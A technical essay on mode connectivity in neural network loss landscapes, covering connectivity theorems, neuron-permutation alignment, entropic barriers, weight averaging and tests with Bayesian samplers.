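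The theorem covers fully connected networks with a convex loss such as cross-entropy. For N training examples, the first hidden layer needs at least 2N neurons, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. The activation function, the non-linear function each neuron applies, must not level off. Leaky ReLU meets this condition, but the more common ReLU does not, because it gives zero for all negative inputs. With ReLU, every hidden layer needs at least 2N neurons. On CIFAR-10 that is 100,000 neurons per layer, and connecting two such layers would take ten billion weights.

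Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the requirement for the first layer from 2N to N + 1. The toy network with the loss ½(ab − 1)² shows why one extra neuron matters. It has one training example and one hidden neuron, and its solutions form two separate curves, one where a and b are both positive and one where both are negative. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through ab = 0, where the loss is 0.5. With a second hidden neuron, the output becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the following path keeps it at 1.

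| Point on the path | a₁, b₁ | a₂, b₂ | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with the second neuron unused | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Second neuron receives the input | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| Second neuron produces the output | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| First neuron changes sign while unused | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| First neuron produces the output again | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| End, with the second neuron unused | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 2 |

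Nguyen's proof uses the same technique on a larger scale. When a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. If a layer is wide enough, one neuron's outgoing weights can always be brought to zero, also without affecting the output.

The path in the table has constant loss, but its curvature rises by half. Another path, with a₁ = b₁ = cos φ and a₂ = b₂ = sin φ, avoids this rise. As φ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, this path joins the same two solutions at zero loss, and the trace stays at 2. The theorem guarantees that a path exists but does not determine its width, so a connected region may or may not contain entropic barriers.

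The theorems also leave out much of ordinary training. Nguyen notes that they do not apply directly to the convolutional networks for which researchers found low-loss paths in 2018. Di Carlo and colleagues use weight decay, but the loss in the theorems does not include it. In the toy example, the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to 3 along the path in the table, so with weight decay the loss would no longer be constant along that path. Nguyen adds that connected sublevel sets do not ensure that gradient descent succeeds, because it can still encounter saddle points or start from a bad initial point.

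Below the required width, the minima can be disconnected. The 2021 note proves this for two-layer networks with at most N hidden neurons, but the proof needs as many linearly independent labels as there are hidden neurons. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and so at most ten linearly independent labels, which limits the counterexample to networks with ten hidden neurons or fewer. Neither result therefore covers practical classifiers. The evidence that a path exists for them is experimental, and it has grown since 2018. Researchers have joined independently trained networks of newer designs, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and compact convolutional transformers, as well as networks trained with different hyperparameters.

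### Straight lines after reordering the neurons

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to another point in parameter space without changing its function. VGG-16 has about 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ such equivalent points, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022).

A straight line between two equivalent points can still cross a high barrier. Suppose a linear network copies two inputs to two outputs, and each of its two hidden neurons carries one input. Swapping the neurons gives a second network with the same function. Halfway between the two networks, both outputs equal the average of the inputs, which is wrong whenever the inputs differ. No curved path of zero loss connects them either. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that in linear networks of this type, reordering neurons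 can connect solutions that otherwise lie in separate parts of the zero-loss set.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021) that barriers between networks trained by SGD are due to differences in the order of their neurons. If the neurons in one network are reordered to match the other's, the straight line between the two solutions should have no barrier. The formal version, which *REPAIR* (2022) restates, applies to sufficiently wide networks and to most, but not all, SGD solutions.

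Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture by reordering one network's neurons to match another's. Their fastest method makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible. Finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, so the method improves the order one layer at a time until it stops changing, which takes seconds to minutes. A second method matches neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The third and most accurate method searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks, but it needs far more computation.

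Reordering removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it did so only in versions much wider than the standard one. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find barrier-free lines early in training, so they regard this connectivity as a product of training rather than of the network's design. They also constructed low-loss solutions that no reordering can join by a barrier-free straight line. These solutions do not come from SGD, so they do not refute the conjecture, but they show that it cannot hold for every low-loss network.

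Other results further limit the single-valley picture. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports notable barriers between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that SGD at large learning rates finds solutions that differ by more than the order of their neurons. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) points out that a later matching method still leaves a low barrier between two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the two-layer networks of *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as width grows, a pattern called double descent. None of these results settles the conjecture, because there are too many possible orderings to check them all, and a search may miss a better one.

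Most of the evidence for a single valley concerns two networks at a time. Even if networks B and C can each be reordered to match A, the line between the reordered B and C may still have a barrier. A single convex valley would require one ordering of each network that works for every pair at once. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier experiments support only the pairwise claim. They found that barriers among three reordered networks shrink as the networks get wider, an early sign that the stronger claim may hold for very wide networks. They also found that one reordering can align two entire training runs, so that the networks match at each stage of training.

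These results show little about how far training can move a network. A researcher can jump to an equivalent point in one operation by reordering the network's units, but SGD would have to get there in small steps. The line that Ainsworth and colleagues find starts from the reordered copy, not from the point where the second run ended. So there could be an entropic barrier between the two original networks even if the line between one of them and the reordered copy of the other has no barrier.

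A line without a loss barrier can still have a bump in curvature, as Di Carlo and colleagues found between siblings that shared their early training. Measuring the curvature along lines between reordered networks would show whether those lines have a bump too. If the conjecture is right and they have none, confinement would matter less for what a network learns. A network confined to one region could still reach every function in the valley, because each would have an equivalent copy nearby.

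### One region that acts as several

Huang and Deng describe the landscape as "a collection of percolating wide valleys rather than discrete basins", and suggest that this structure makes it easier for stochastic optimizers to explore. They attribute the connections to two symmetries, rescaling the weights and reordering the neurons. Rescaling is continuous, so it creates paths along which the loss stays constant, but reordering only creates separate copies of a solution and doesn't explain the paths between them. An optimizer can explore connected valleys without climbing in loss, but whether it does so also depends on how long that takes.

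A simple model shows how a connected region can act as several. Suppose that two equally large rooms are joined by a narrow passage, and that a model in either room waits an average time τ before it moves to the other. If crossings happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of finding the model in the other room after a time t is

$$P(t)=\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2t/\tau}\right)$$

The table gives this chance for three passages, with both times measured in ordinary training runs.

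| Average wait before crossing | After 0.01 runs | After 1 run | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 runs | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 runs | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 runs | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |

At 50 per cent, the model's position no longer depends on where it started, and the two rooms act as one. After one run, this holds only for the passage with the shortest wait. After 100 runs, it also holds for the next one, although the landscape has not changed. The number of separate regions therefore depends on how long training lasts.

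Whether two regions act as one also depends on the noise. Under white noise, the first learning-rate cut used by Di Carlo and colleagues slows random motion by a factor of 25 per step. A passage that a model would cross in a tenth of a run before the cut then takes 2.5 runs, so two regions that acted as one now act as two. But reducing the noise can also join regions, because a model with little noise can roll into a narrow passage if the loss falls on the way in.

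The number of valleys a landscape has in practice depends on the optimizer as well as the loss function. With label noise, SGD and Adam reduce different measures of sharpness, so SGD can drift towards the middle of a level path that is an entropic barrier for Adam.

Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that entropic barriers effectively break up the valley into disconnected regions. Their measurements make this plausible but do not establish it. A stretch of high curvature on one path does not divide a region in many dimensions, because other paths may go around it. The valley is effectively divided only if every route between two solutions is hard to cross, including routes with a small rise in loss. Di Carlo and colleagues found a similar rise in curvature on several paths, but neither of their search methods looks for wide routes, so an easier route may exist.

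### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages the weights of networks from late in one training run, rather than their predictions. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that SWA may average minima that are connected by low-loss paths but separated by entropic barriers. If so, SGD could not easily reach the averaged weights by diffusion.

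Ordinary SWA is an unlikely place to find such barriers. It averages networks from a single training run, which moved from each network to the next, so any barriers between them were low enough to cross in the time available. An entropic barrier also requires the middle to be sharper than the ends, but *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) claims that the average is flatter. Averages of networks from separate runs would be a better place to look.

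An average of network states can also be hard to reach by diffusion when no barrier exists. Suppose a network moves under white noise in a single valley with 900 stiff directions. At any moment it is some distance from the floor in nearly all of them. Averaging ten independent states cancels most of these displacements and reduces the expected extra loss, meaning the loss above the valley floor, to a tenth. A single noisy network has a chance of less than 10⁻²⁷⁴ of having so little extra loss at a given moment, because it would have to be unusually close to the floor in hundreds of directions at once. Lowering the learning rate would bring it there easily. SWA's success is therefore not evidence for entropic barriers, even though it reaches points that a diffusing network almost never visits.

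Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into two parts. One had 20 per cent of the images from the first 50 classes and 80 per cent from the other 50, and the second had the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 on each part, reordered the units of one network to match the other, and averaged the weights. On the combined data, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original, although not a higher accuracy. Neither training run would have reached this average by itself, because the average depends on both data sets and on a jump to a reordered copy. But they did not measure curvature, so their results cannot show whether an entropic barrier surrounds the average.

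A direct test would be to measure the curvature at the averaged network, then resume training from it with noise as strong as in the original runs. If the average lies on an entropic barrier, repeated runs should drift back towards one or other of the original networks. If it lies in a wide region between them, the runs should stay near it or wander without a preferred direction. Di Carlo and colleagues propose studying how averaged networks connect to other minima, but have not yet done so.

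### Overfitting solutions

A large network can fit its training images in ways that work badly on new ones. Di Carlo and colleagues ask why SGD, after it has found a good solution, does not diffuse along the valley into regions that overfit. They suggest that entropic barriers may keep it out, and call this a promising direction for future work. In the abstract of a talk, Di Carlo and colleagues state more confidently that entropic confinement "biases optimization away from poorly generalizing minima".

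Their experiments do not test the idea. They trained the networks at both ends of each path the same way on the same data, so neither end represents an overfitting solution. They measured a rise in curvature between two ordinary solutions. For the idea to hold, a rise of the right form would also have to appear between good and bad solutions.

An entropic barrier works in both directions. If good and overfitting solutions were equally flat, with a sharper stretch between them, the barrier would help keep a network from overfitting, but it would also trap one that had already overfitted. For training to favour good solutions regardless of where it starts, the overfitting solutions would have to be sharper themselves. If each of 1,000 stiff curvatures were 10 per cent higher there, white noise would favour the good solutions by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰ at equilibrium, with no barrier in between.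 The preference for good solutions would then be explained by a steady slope in free energy.

That link between sharpness and overfitting is disputed. Rescaling the weights can make a network sharper without changing its function, so sharp networks can generalize well. Yang and colleagues did find the link in a small network, where copies made later in training ended in flatter and better solutions. This suggests that noise moves networks out of poor regions, whereas a shield would keep them from entering. The two-valley model of Yang and colleagues explains this movement with energetic barriers.

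Di Carlo and colleagues also cite *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), in which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found that models in similar convex basins share generalization properties. Ainsworth and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that straight lines between fine-tuned models sometimes have barriers. The paper supports the idea that a model's region affects how it generalizes. But a rise in loss along a straight line is an energetic barrier, so this finding does not show that entropy separates the regions.

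A test would need a network deliberately trained to overfit, for example by fitting the correct training labels along with wrong labels on additional images. Researchers could join it to an ordinary network by a path with low loss on the original training set, measure the curvature along that path, and release copies from both ends and from points in between. Copies released near the overfitting end should stay there if only a barrier separates the two networks. If the overfitting solution is simply sharper, they should drift towards the ordinary network and improve on new images along the way. Good solutions could also be common because random initial parameters lead training to them so reliably that it never comes near an overfitting region, in which case nothing would be needed to keep it out.

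### Sampling with constant noise

Bayesian samplers look like a natural way to test whether networks can travel between connected solutions. They move through parameter space with noise of known strength, which does not fade as the loss falls. Over a long enough run, a correct sampler spends a share of its steps in each region equal to that region's share of the Bayesian posterior. Samplers started at different points should therefore end up with the same distribution, and if each stays in its own region instead, something separates those regions.

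The temperature determines what such a test can detect. When the loss is an average over N training examples, the posterior, apart from the prior, is a Boltzmann distribution at a temperature of 1/N, which is 0.00002 for CIFAR-10. A rise in loss of 0.016, about the average barrier on the ResNet-20 paths of Draxler and colleagues, is 800 times this temperature and lowers the density by a factor of about 10³⁴⁷. A neck with 1,000 stiff directions, each with 10 per cent higher curvature than at the ends, lowers it by a factor of only 5 × 10²⁰. If a sampler fails to cross at this temperature, the cause is therefore most likely a small rise in loss, unless the loss on the path rises by less than about 0.001, or 6 per cent of that average barrier.

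The effect could reverse on the paths of Di Carlo and colleagues, where the loss is often lower in the interior than at the ends. If it were lower by 0.01, the drop would equal 500 times the temperature, compared with 48 times for the neck. A Bayesian sampler would then move into the middle of the path, whereas the noisier SGD in the projected runs returned to the end. Seeing this move would not confirm their account, nor would its absence refute it. An informative test would compare several temperatures on the same path, including one high enough for the entropic term to outweigh the drop in loss.

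Every reordering of a VGG-16 network has the same posterior density, so a sampler would have to visit all 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ equivalent copies to explore the whole distribution. No sampler can do this, but missing copies doesn't affect its predictions. Researchers therefore have to compare the networks' predictions, or reorder the sampled networks before comparing their weights. Matching predictions don't prove that the samplers crossed between regions, because each region may contain the same range of functions. To detect a crossing, researchers would need to track each sampler's position relative to known solutions, as the projected SGD experiment did on a single path.

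The thermal-noise experiments of Jules and colleagues come close to this kind of test because they used white noise at a controlled temperature, but they did not include a second solution. Repeating them with two solutions joined by a known low-loss path would show whether a network crosses from one to the other, and at which temperatures, without the fading noise that complicates the same question for SGD.
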